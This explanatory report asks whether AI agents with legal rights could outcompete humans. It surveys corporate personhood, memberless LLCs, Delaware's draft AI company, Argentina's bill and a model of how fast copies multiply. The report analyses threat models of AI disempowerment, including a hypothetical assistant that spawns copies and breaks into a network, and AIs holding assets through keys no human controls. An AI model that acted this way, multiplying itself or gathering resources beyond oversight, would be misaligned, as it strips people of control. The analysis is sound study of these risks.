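# Could AI agents with legal rights outcompete humans, and would limits on their personhood prevent it?

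## What is the scenario, and what has legal personhood to do with it?

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans and companies are both legal persons, so a supplier with an unpaid bill can sue a firm without finding out which employee placed the order. Current law treats AI systems as tools, and the people and companies that make and use them are responsible for the results. Some governments are considering changing this. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a legal category for "non-human corporations", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari objected the following week, according to La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026). The US state of Delaware is exploring a business entity that an AI agent would run alone.

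In *It's game over for people if AI gains legal personhood*, an April 2025 opinion piece in The Hill, Josh Harlan argues that AI systems could gather legal rights, such as the rights to own property and hold financial assets, until they become "an economic force that humans cannot easily challenge". He thinks this slow process is the real threat, rather than the more common worry that an AI will break free of its makers. Brakel's *Should AIs be people too?* (2026) quotes Harari's version, in which companies with no humans in them become the most successful in the world, lobby politicians and take people to court. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Hoel and Aguirre go further and argue that almost any right for AIs starts a slide towards disempowerment, meaning that humans lose the ability to steer the economy and the state. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein draw the opposite conclusion in *AI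 Rights for Human Safety*, arguing that rights to contract, own property and sue would make conflict between humans and AIs less likely.

### What personhood contains

Something either is or isn't a legal person, but the rights and duties that come with the status vary widely, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (Chesterman, 2020) explains. A company can typically own property, make contracts, borrow, sue, be sued and be found guilty of crimes, but it cannot vote. Even the United States, which has arguably gone furthest in giving companies constitutional protection, denies them the right against self-incrimination. Ecuador's constitution gives nature rights but no obligations.

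Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe personhood as a bundle of rights and obligations that a society can assign separately. One of their examples is the ship. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a vessel and, if its owners stay away, sell it to pay a claim. Nobody thinks the ship is conscious, but the court can seize it even though its owners may be abroad or behind a chain of shell companies. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 for a different reason, to recognise it as an ancestor of the local Māori people, so the river's personhood consists mostly of what people owe it. For AIs, Leibo and colleagues suggest choosing whichever rights and obligations solve a practical problem, for instance making an AI liable to sanctions without giving it a vote.

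The scenario depends mainly on economic rights: to own property, make enforceable contracts, and go to court over either. An AI could have all of these without the right to vote, and without anyone deciding whether it has feelings.

Lawyers also distinguish natural persons, who are human beings, from juristic persons, which are entities such as companies that the law gives some of a person's rights. Hoel and Aguirre trace the distinction to a 1250 commentary on Church law by Pope Innocent IV, which treated a monastery as a *persona ficta*, or fictional person, with rights of a different kind from a human's because it had no soul. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that no government may restrict the core rights of a natural person, whereas governments create juristic persons and can dissolve them. The paper therefore holds that switching off AI-run companies poses no problem.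 This seems right as a statement of law, but the fear is about a later stage, when governments would still have the legal power to dissolve such companies but nobody would be able to use it.

### Why companies have economic rights

For most of European history, people who went into business together did so as partners, and creditors could pursue each partner's house and savings for the firm's debts. The modern company grew out of long-distance trade. Brakel dates the first modern corporate personhood to the Dutch East India Company in 1602, though some of its features came later. Dari-Mattiacci, Gelderblom and colleagues (2017) show in *The Emergence of the Corporate Form* that the company could not sustain the military spending that trade in Asia required under its original statute. In 1612 the state overruled the shareholders and barred them from withdrawing their capital. General limited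 liability followed in 1623.

Limited liability means that a company's owners lose no more than they put in when the company cannot pay its debts. Chesterman notes that it is usually justified as a way to encourage people to invest and start businesses. It also moves risk onto creditors and accident victims, so legal systems attach safeguards. The company must warn the people it deals with by putting "Ltd" or something similar in its name, and a court can sometimes "pierce the veil" and hold the owners liable if they have misused the company's separate legal status.

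A less famous protection runs in the other direction and prevents the owners' personal creditors from seizing the company's assets. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006) call it entity shielding in *Law and the Rise of the Firm*. Hansmann and Kraakman had already argued, in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, that this is the essential function of company law and that limited liability is a distant second.

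An AI that owned itself would have no shareholders for limited liability to protect, at least until it set up subsidiaries of its own. Personhood would instead give it assets of its own, which outsiders could claim only for its own debts. Limited liability matters much more where humans own the AI company. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, their owners can split a business into many of them, each with too little money to pay for the harm it causes.

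Many proposals for AI personhood aim to hold AIs accountable for harm. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they cause. But a defendant with no property cannot pay damages, and Chesterman observes that the ability to be sued has to come with the ability to own property and take on debt. A legislature that only wanted to make AIs liable could therefore end up granting them the rights the scenario depends on.

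Contracts are a weaker reason for legal personhood than they seem. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, points out that software already makes binding agreements on behalf of people, and that laws such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in the United States uphold them. When the program makes a mistake, the law treats it as an extension of its user, who is bound as if by a slip of the pen. An AI agent trading under this arrangement can make a great deal of money, but all of it belongs to someone else, whereas economic rights would allow the agent to keep it. Chesterman argues that most states could give AIs legal personality but none has to, and that all should refrain for now.

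### Agents and copies

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as buying, selling or writing software, with little human direction. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) borrow the example of instructing a capable agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent would have to find suppliers, set prices and make deals that its instructions did not specify. Hadfield and Koh also warn that developers cannot be sure what goal an agent is pursuing, because nobody can fully determine how training has shaped its behaviour.

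An AI agent runs on a model, which is in effect a large stored file. A copy is one running instance of that model, and many copies can run at once from the same file. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate the trouble this causes with a hypothetical case set in 2030. A person with slow internet accepts an AI assistant's offer of help. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models, which in turn consult an outside service. Three months later the FBI comes to the person's home because an AI somewhere in the chain broke into a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist. It is not obvious whether the assistant and its copies were one actor or eighteen, and a law that granted rights to "an AI" would have to settle that question.

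Arbel and colleagues propose attaching legal rights to a company, which they call an A-corp. Humans would own the company and AIs would run it, and only actions carrying its digital certificate would count as its own. They expect this to work because agents need resources whatever their goals are, above all compute (the chips, electricity and data-centre time needed to run them). They argue that AIs in charge of an A-corp would therefore guard its assets carefully and so respond to fines. Other people worry about AIs owning property for the same reason, since AIs could use it to buy compute.

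Copying makes AI systems harder to compare with ordinary companies. Brakel writes that the Dutch East India Company could act only as fast as its human officers, while an AI system could become thousands or millions of near-identical versions overnight. The system's file can be copied that quickly, but each running copy needs its own share of compute, which somebody has to pay for.

### The five links

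The feared scenario is a chain of five links.

1. **An AI gains economic rights, in law or in effect.** A statute could grant them outright. They could also arise in practice, where a human's name is on the papers but no human makes decisions or takes money out. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that earns enough to pay its own server costs and is still running years after its owner has died.

2. **It earns more than it costs to run, and it keeps the surplus.** Earning is a question of ability and of market prices. Keeping is a question of law.

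3. **It spends the surplus on compute and more copies.** Suppose, with invented figures, that a copy costs $1,000 a month to run and brings in $1,100. Ten copies then earn enough to run an eleventh, which goes to work as well.

4. **AIs come to earn and own most of what there is.** For this the growth has to continue after the easy work has gone, with copies competing against one another as well as against people, and it has to outpace the growth of what humans own.

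5. **Humans lose the power to reverse this.** Governments could no longer tax the AIs' wealth, dissolve their companies or withdraw their rights, or could do so only at a price that nobody would pay.

Legal personhood bears directly on the first link and on the second half of the second. The later links are about economics and politics. The scenario depends on every link, so a safeguard would have to break only one, provided the same outcome couldn't be reached another way.

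AI agents may be able to outcompete humans even without legal rights. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which machines can produce either goods for humans or more machines. Some machines are "mutants" that multiply faster than they should, and nobody can perfectly tell them from sound ones. Prices then stop directing resources to human uses, the mutants take over in every stable outcome, and human consumption falls to zero. This is a theoretical extreme, but the runaway copying results from a failure to detect the mutants and doesn't require the machines to have legal rights.

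In a human-owned AI company, AI agents run the business day to day, but the profits and assets ultimately belong to humans. Like many growing firms, such a company can reinvest everything it earns, in this case in compute, so much of the scenario can happen without any AI owning anything. A self-owning AI holds assets for itself, directly or through a company, and no human is entitled to them. If any human can draw the profits, sell the shares or wind up the business, the company is human-owned, even if that human rarely checks the accounts. Harlan's warning about AI systems holding assets is about self-ownership. An Argentine-style "non-human corporation" could be either, depending on who holds the shares.

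### Three different losses

Harlan writes of a threat to human "prosperity and freedom", and much of the debate also pairs the two. The threat actually involves three losses, which need not happen together.

Wages would fall if AI copies could do people's jobs for less than people can live on. Workers would be affected the same way whether shareholders owned the copies or the copies owned themselves, but shareholders who owned them might gain more from the profits than they lost in pay.

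Humans could get richer while their share of total wealth shrinks. If they own everything in an economy worth 100, and later own 300 in an economy worth 3,000, they have three times as much as before but only a tenth of the total. Self-owning AIs could reduce humanity's share in this way. Human-owned AI companies could not do so by themselves, though they could leave most of the wealth with a few people.

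Loss of control is different again, because people can lose control over something and still be paid. Harlan cites a 2015 essay by the entrepreneur Peter Reinhardt about Uber drivers, who earn money by driving where a dispatching program sends them. The Dutch East India Company's shareholders are an older example. After 1612 they could no longer withdraw their capital from the company, but in the long run the profits made up for it. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues add that investors could accept locked-in capital only where political institutions limited the risk of expropriation. The shareholders gave up control of their money, but humans still controlled the state that protected it. In the fifth link, people lose that protection too.

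## Can an AI already own or run a business?

An AI agent can already run a business that somebody else owns, since the law treats the agent's contracts as the firm's own. Ownership is harder because an AI is not a legal person in the United States, but it can control a company that is one. Shawn Bayern, who teaches law at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that existing law lets a human set up such a company and then leave it. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019), he guesses that a hundred lawyers asked whether a robot could buy a house would probably all say no, but he thinks they would be wrong in practice.

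### A company with no members

Bayern's argument concerns the limited liability company, or LLC. Its owners, called "members", govern it through a private contract, the operating agreement. They can put almost any rule in it, including one that the company will do whatever a particular program decides. Businesses already do this in a small way when software calculates an owner's pay by a formula that no human follows in detail.

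Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder files the paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as the software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the company the machines the software runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, and the company has no members left.

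The company can still own a house, sign contracts and sue. A program makes its decisions, and nobody inside the company can overrule it. Regulators can still restrict the company, creditors can sue it, and the state can ask a court to dissolve it. The program would need some way to hire a lawyer, because a company that doesn't answer a lawsuit loses by default. Bayern suggests the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving. The software could be as simple as an automated broker of cloud storage.

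Most objections concern the fourth step, since LLC laws usually dissolve a company that has no members. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, the model for more than twenty states' laws, this happens after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern replies that the 90 days are only a default, which the operating agreement can lengthen or remove. New York's law allows 180 days or any other period the operating agreement sets. Virginia lets people form an LLC without members and sets no default time limit.

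Legislators wrote these rules with more ordinary uses in mind, such as "shelf" companies, which lawyers form in advance and keep until a client needs one.

### Companies that own each other

For states that might require an LLC to have a member, Bayern proposes a variant with two companies. The founder creates both, gives each an operating agreement that defers to the software, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company still has a member, but the two are owned only by each other. Traditional corporate law stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary it controls. LLC laws typically contain no such rule, and Bayern notes that the scheme would work even if neither company ever voted.

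Human members could also stay on without any real power. Bayern imagines a company that pays a thousand scattered strangers a small sum each to become members. Any new decision needs 990 votes, but twenty members have been paid extra to always vote no, so none can pass. Four sympathetic people would probably do just as well, if they promised not to interfere and the company's agreement required their decisions to be unanimous. Courts can dissolve a company whose members are deadlocked, but they rarely do.

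Bayern contrasts these schemes with a simpler one in which the founder remains the sole member and promises not to interfere with the software. That company is still human-owned, because the founder could rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the money. The company with a thousand strangers as its nominal owners is in practice very close to a self-owning AI, because none of them can take its assets.

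### Would a court allow it?

Bayern's main critic is Matthew Scherer, who argues that courts would not recognise a company without members. New York's law defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so in Scherer's view a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. He also reads the references to members and managers throughout the statutes as a sign that legislators wanted humans in charge. He expects judges to reject a result they find absurd, even if the wording permits it.

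Bayern has good answers on the wording. The New York definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and a later section of the same law expressly provides for a period without members. The body that drafts uniform state laws has told its drafters since 1953 to keep substantive rules out of definitions. Even if a court found that a company had dissolved, the company would only enter a winding-up period, which can last for years, and it could still sell property and sue during that time.

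His prediction about absurdity is less secure. He describes an LLC under a robot's control that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company. Bayern asks what they could sue for, and whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money too. These are fair questions, but nobody in his example is harmed. The first memberless company a judge sees might well be a defendant that has injured someone and can't pay, and the judge would then have a strong reason to look for a human who could.

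Most courts' views may not matter much. American courts decide questions about a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed, so Bayern's method has to succeed in only one state. Operating agreements are also private, and companies don't have to file them. A founder who expected trouble could put a false name on the papers as the member.

Bayern accepts that legislatures could repeal the provisions he relies on. Government Technology reports that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, has said an AI agent probably could not form an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. In Bayern's method a human forms the LLC, so they may both be right. The first step of the scenario seems to need one willing human and a court that doesn't object afterwards.

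### Two reactions

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepts that Bayern's method works and finds it alarming. LoPucki defines an algorithmic entity as a company or other legal entity with no human controller, and predicts that these entities will do best at first in crime and terrorism, because their advantage over companies run by people is greatest there. The company gives the program that controls it an identity. People who trade with it see an ordinary company name, and the program can build up wealth without anyone knowing it is a program.

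*Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, an essay in *Science* by Daniel Gervais and John Nay (2023), starts from much the same legal premise but comes to the opposite conclusion. Gervais is a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Nay later founded Norm Ai, which sells legal compliance software. They would rather give AI a legal form than try to ban powerful systems, because people can sue a company. In a newspaper version of the argument, they add that in some states an LLC can already lose its last human owner by accident, for instance when all the partners die.

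Their case also relies on insurance. Businesses usually require one another to carry liability insurance, so an AI running an LLC would have to understand and obey the law to keep its policy, and therefore its customers. This is plausible for a company that sells to respectable firms, but it does little about the criminals LoPucki describes, whose customers don't require insurance.

### Holding money without a company

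An AI can also hold money without a company. A bank has to identify its customers before it opens an account, but a cryptocurrency network doesn't. To spend coins, a user signs the transfer with a private key, which is a long secret number. The network accepts any transfer with a valid signature, whether a person or a program made it. Keeping your own key instead of leaving it with an exchange is called self-custody. If a program generates a key and stores it where no human can read it, only the program can spend the coins that key controls.

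An AI that controls coins by holding their key has something more like possession than ownership. If it isn't a legal person, it has no title for a court to protect, and it can't sue to get the coins back if a thief copies the key. A court might decide that the coins belong to the person who deployed the program, but ordering that person to hand them over would achieve little if they had never had the key.

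Self-custody has practical weaknesses too. The program runs on somebody's computer, and whoever administers that computer can usually switch it off and may be able to find the key. A company that issues stablecoins, which are tokens it promises to redeem for ordinary money, can often freeze them, whereas Bitcoin has no issuer that could do so.

With a wallet, an AI could keep what it earns and pay for services online. It would still struggle to buy land or enforce a contract, and a company would help with both. LoPucki described online businesses that were already starting to combine a wallet with a company. They ran independently of their human owners, took payment in online currencies and hired people for the offline work.

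Some American states have passed laws for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO's rules and common funds sit in programs on a blockchain, called smart contracts, and its members usually vote with tokens. Vermont allows an LLC to provide for its governance "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology, as Bayern notes. Wyoming's 2021 law lets a DAO register as an LLC and declare itself "algorithmically managed", as long as its smart contracts can be updated. Forming the DAO requires at least one member, and under the law as originally enacted, it dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year.

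Wyoming therefore lets software run a company without making the software its owner. Whether all the members could later leave depends on Wyoming's general LLC law, one of the state laws that Bayern and Scherer disagree about. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a student clinic that was considering an "AI DAO LLC" whose first business would be producing inventions, though the clinic acknowledged that differing state rules made the plan uncertain.

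### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

More than two million companies have their legal home in Delaware, and their taxes and fees provide about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware, a local news site. In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban posted on X that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, replied "On it!" and linked to a project already under way.

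The result is a 36-page draft bill dated 2 June, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). It would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC) and a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which selected firms can be exempt from some state rules.

An AIC has one member, who owns it, and an AI agent as its manager. The member can be a human or a Delaware company, but one AIC cannot own another. But in the sandbox, only Delaware entities may apply, so a human who wanted an AIC would have to own it through an LLC or a similar entity.

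The agent runs the business and must document every action in a signed record that the member can read. The member can dissolve the AIC at any time. Under the June draft, only the member can start a lawsuit in the AIC's name, although supporters of the plan have described it differently. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that an AIC will be able to sue and be sued "at the agent's direction".

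The rules on money are strict. The member must put in enough cash at the start for the AIC to be "adequately capitalized", and must add more whenever it falls short. To qualify, the AIC has to:

- be able to continue as a going concern;
- have enough capital for its line of business;
- be able to pay its debts as they come due;
- have assets worth more than its liabilities plus a minimum amount, which the secretary of state sets;
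- hold at least that minimum in cash or something close to it.

In return, the member generally doesn't have to pay the AIC's debts. This protection doesn't cover fraud, wilful violations of law, or business outside the AIC's stated purpose that the member knew or should have known about. A member who lets the AIC run short of capital also loses part of the protection. Under the draft, the agent is presumed to have intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, so nobody can escape blame by arguing that software has no intentions.

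The duty to add capital may undo much of this protection. Suppose, with invented figures, that the minimum is $100,000 and an AIC with $300,000 in assets loses a lawsuit for $1 million. To be adequately capitalised again, it would need more than $1.1 million in assets, so the member would owe it a little over $800,000. A creditor can enforce that duty on the AIC's behalf. Yet another clause says members are not liable for the AIC's debts merely because they are members. It isn't clear how a court would reconcile the two. Jenkins (2026), in *Delaware Contemplates an “Artificial Intelligence Company”*, mentions that Ann Lipton of the Business Law Prof Blog also doubts that owners would get the protection they expect. Jenkins himself wonders why anyone would want to shield "the owners of Skynet", a reference to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

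A committee with ten voting members would decide which firms to admit. It would include the secretary of state, the attorney general, the chief justice of the state's supreme court and the chair of the AI Commission, along with two lawyers and two people with AI experience. Applicants would have to show that they can shut down their agent. They could ask for exemptions from particular state rules, though the agency in charge of a rule could refuse. Nobody could appeal the committee's decision in court.

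Once admitted, an AIC could not engage in banking, and it could trade only with other entities, not with individual consumers. It would have to tell those entities beforehand that it is a temporary test, that Delaware doesn't endorse it, and where they can complain.

The secretary of state or a deputy could immediately suspend a firm and order its AIC dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the firm was breaking the law or harming the state's residents. The firm could appeal to the committee but no further. Creditors and the attorney general could also ask Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, to order a dissolution.

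Each test must finish within 24 months, and the sandbox closes 30 months after it starts. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move the AIC into permanent law if the trial goes well.

The draft also blocks Bayern's method, because an AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, and the operating agreement cannot change this. A human owner's ownership ends at death, so an AI could not keep running its AIC afterward. However, the member can be an LLC, and the draft does not require that LLC to have a human owner, so in principle the member could itself be one of Bayern's ownerless companies. The committee would probably notice, because applicants must disclose their key personnel and name a human contact. It can also add its own requirements.

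So a Delaware AIC would almost always be a human-owned AI company, much like the A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* raises a separate concern that the plan's promoters are the official who would run it and the founder of a firm helping to build it. State Representative Cyndie Romer told Spotlight Delaware that the General Assembly would not consider the proposal until 2027, so it is still a draft in December 2026.

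### Argentina's non-human corporation

Argentine law does not currently allow companies without people. A company's partners must be humans or entities that humans represent, according to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*. In May 2026, Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill that would replace the 1972 general companies law, introduce automated companies and give decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) a legal form.

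Milei's government says that under the bill, AI agents or robots could run a company that signs contracts and holds assets, and human shareholders would be optional. But legal analyses summarised in The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) find that even the most autonomous version, which is modelled on a DAO, needs several humans. It must have a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Where money-laundering rules apply, it also needs a human compliance officer.

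Carlos Fossaceca, who teaches the law of damages at the Catholic University of Argentina, takes a similar view of liability in *Algocracia y DAO*. He writes that the administrator of a DAO would be liable for harm caused by their own deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers or breach of the law, and that the promoter would be jointly liable.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different roles. A representative signs documents and a promoter may have to pay debts, but neither role entitles anyone to the profits, so a company could have both and still have no human owner. If shareholders are optional, the Argentine bill would permit a self-owning AI, with a few humans carrying some of the risk. Those humans might not get the profits or the power to close the company, both of which Delaware's draft gives to the human.

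It is also uncertain how long the promoter's liability would matter. The company's obligations at formation are likely to be small, but it could take on much larger ones years later. A creditor might then be able to claim only against the company's own assets, unless an administrator had done something wrong.

The bill met doubts about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs when Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended it before a Senate committee in June (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). He answered that there is no reason to think such companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). In August, with the bill still before the Senate, the government decided to amend it, mainly in the part on automated companies (El Día,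 2026, *Reformar las reformas*). A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and DAOs but combines them with human responsibility and the identification of beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control a company.

No Senate vote had been reported by early December 2026, so the version of the bill that Congress finally votes on may differ from the one described in the table below.

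### Who owns, who runs and who pays

| Arrangement | Who owns it | Who runs it | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLC that uses an AI agent (legal now) | Its members | The agent, as far as the members allow | The LLC, from its own assets |
| LLC with no members (disputed) | Nobody | The software | The LLC only |
| Two LLCs that own each other (disputed) | Each other | The software | Whichever LLC caused the harm |
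| LLC with powerless members (probably legal now) | Humans, on paper | The software | The LLC only |
| Cryptocurrency under a key that only the AI holds | Unclear in law | The AI | Whoever deployed the AI, if anyone can find them |
| Wyoming DAO under algorithmic management (legal now) | Its members | Smart contracts, which must remain open to updates | The DAO, from its own assets |
| Delaware AIC (draft) | One member, which in the sandbox must be a Delaware entity | An AI agent, though the member can dissolve the company | The AIC, and the member in cases such as fraud or too little capital |
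| Argentine DAO-style company (bill, with amendments pending) | Possibly no human | AI agents, with a human representative for some acts | The company, the promoter for obligations at formation, and administrators for their own misconduct |

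## How fast could self-owning AIs multiply, and what would stop them?

An AI agent with its own company or wallet could spend its earnings on running more copies of itself. How fast the copies multiplied would depend on how much each one earned, how much it cost to run, and how much compute was available.

### Raising a worker and starting a copy

It takes about twenty years to raise and train a human worker. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that a couple can have only about one child a year, and the child needs about fifteen years to reach sexual maturity. Software has neither delay, and Bostrom thinks a population of minds running on computers could double in "days or less".

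The economist Robin Hanson described the same contrast ten years earlier in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Uploads are computer models of particular people's brains, accurate enough to behave as those people would. A copy could start work immediately because it would already have the original's education and experience. Hanson concluded that the main limits on copying would be economic and political: who would pay for the copies, and who would try to prevent copying.

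AI agents resemble uploads in this respect. A developer pays to train a model once, and every copy benefits from that training, but each copy still needs hardware. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that manufacturers can build hardware quickly as long as its output pays for it, so the number of digital minds could grow exponentially until something else ran short.

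### The growth rule

Suppose it takes capital of *k* to start a copy, mostly for hardware. Each month the copy earns *r* and costs *c* to run, which includes setting money aside to replace the hardware when it wears out. If the AI reinvests a share *s* of the surplus, the number of copies grows each month by

*s*(*r* − *c*) / *k*

Suppose, with invented figures, that starting a copy of an AI costs $10,000, and that each copy earns $3,000 a month and costs $2,000 to run. A hundred copies then have a monthly surplus of $100,000, enough to start ten more. If the AI reinvests everything, the number of copies grows by 10% a month, doubling in a little over seven months and reaching about 30,000 after five years. If it reinvests only half the surplus, the number grows by 5% a month and doubles in about fourteen months.

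An AI can also rent its compute. Then *k* may be little more than the first month's rent, so even a small surplus allows fast growth, but *c* includes the provider's profit.

This rule applies to any firm that reinvests its profits, since the surplus divided by the capital is the ordinary return on an investment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same loop, in which better AI raises output and the output pays for more compute, and applies it both to whole economies and to the revenue of a single AI firm. But a bakery that spends its profits on ovens still has to find bakers, while an AI company that spends them on compute also gets more workers.

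Ownership matters mainly because it affects *s*. Human shareholders can reinvest everything, but most eventually want some of the money. A self-owning AI has no shareholders to pay. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe three possible arrangements. Each copy could keep all its earnings in its own wallet, all the copies could share a wallet with the developer who released them, or each copy could send the developer part of its surplus once its balance passed a threshold. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because those give developers a reason to build the agents.

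Borrowing would speed up growth. If a lender put up half the $10,000 for each copy at 1% interest a month, the AI would need only $5,000 of its own and would earn $950 a month after interest, so it could grow by 19% a month. Lenders usually want a borrower they can take to court, so an AI with legal personhood could probably borrow much more easily than one with only a cryptocurrency wallet. Economic rights would therefore affect how fast AIs multiply as well as who keeps the proceeds.

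Shutdowns would slow the growth of self-owning AIs. Qu and colleagues point out that a line of copies survives only if it starts new copies faster than people shut existing ones down. In the example, if a cloud company shut down 12% of the copies every month, the population would shrink even though each copy was profitable.

### What slows the growth down

The earnings in the example can't stay at $3,000. More copies offering the same service push its price down, as they would in any market. Suppose that each doubling in the number of copies cuts what each one earns by 10%, while running costs stay at $2,000:

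| Copies | Monthly earnings per copy | Monthly surplus per copy | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | 10% |
| 2,000 | $2,700 | $700 | 7% |
| 4,000 | $2,430 | $430 | 4.3% |
| 8,000 | $2,187 | $187 | 1.9% |
| 16,000 | $1,968 | −$32 | None |

Growth stops before the fourth doubling, when *r* has fallen to *c*. It would stop sooner if the copies also bid up the price of chips and electricity, because that raises both *k* and *c*. Doubling *k* alone halves the growth rate.

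The copies could move into another line of work when their first filled up. Hanson expected uploads to do this wherever the pay covered the cost of training and somebody would lend them the money. He also expected it to take time. People learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, and a large family of identical workers might do badly in trades that depend on fresh ideas. So growth could stall in one market after another long before it stalled in the whole economy.

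Growth models of AI include constraints of this kind. *GATE* (2025), which links spending on AI development to automation and economic growth, allows for bottlenecks where some parts of the economy improve more slowly than others. It also includes investment frictions, energy limits, and the heat that very large amounts of computing would release.

### How much compute there is

The most immediate physical limit is the supply of AI chips, which analysts measure in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. In January, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses. The estimate came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. By July, according to its *AI data centers*, demand had reached tens of gigawatts.

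Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. That is about 8% a month, so the AI in the example would be growing only a little faster than the supply of chips. Suppose self-owning AIs started with a millionth of the world's compute, and the total kept growing 2.5-fold a year. They would need about 60 years to take over all of it if they grew at 10% a month, and about eleven years at 20%. No trend of this kind is likely to last 60 years, but the comparison shows that a small population of AIs can grow very fast while its share of the world's compute rises slowly.

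Human-owned companies are already growing at about the rate in the example. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, when it had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their capacity faster than the world's total has grown because their revenue and funding have risen rapidly. A self-owning AI would have to outbid them for chips, probably without their access to investors.

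It would also have to rent compute from a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they may not be able to build much faster. Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks that speeding up chip production further would require dramatic economic changes. In June 2026, it projected that these five companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year.

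The cost of running one copy of a frontier model is hard to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, but this covers research and training as well as serving customers. Qu and colleagues cite a reported running cost of about $1 an hour for MiniMax M2.5, a cheaper model, or around $730 a month if it runs continuously. A frontier model usually needs several chips, but the same chips can serve many users at once.

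Buying the hardware costs far more than the $10,000 in the example. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre holds about 700,000 H100-equivalents and cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. If each copy needed its own H100-equivalent, it would have to make a profit of $5,000 a month for the population to grow by 10% a month. Electricity would add little to the cost. The same data centre draws 1.1 gigawatts, so power for one H100-equivalent costs about $90 a month, assuming a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The supply of electricity is more likely to limit growth than its price, because new power plants and grid connections take years to build.

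Running costs are also falling quickly. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. But a self-owning AI's competitors also see their costs fall, so the price it can charge for its services soon drops too. It would have a larger surplus to reinvest only if its costs fell before its competitors' did, and only until they caught up.

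### Why counting copies is misleading

An AI with money to spend could switch to a larger model, run its current one faster, or let it work longer on each problem, instead of buying more copies. A single large system might then do the work of a thousand small ones, and counting copies would leave out nearly all of the growth.

Counting copies can just as easily overstate how much AIs have multiplied. Lo and Zhao (2026) mention in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. Those 10,000 copies could equally count as one project by one company. Copies can also be very short-lived. Shulman and Bostrom expect owners to delete outdated digital minds and immediately run newer ones on the same hardware, so the number ever created could be enormous while the number running stayed the same.

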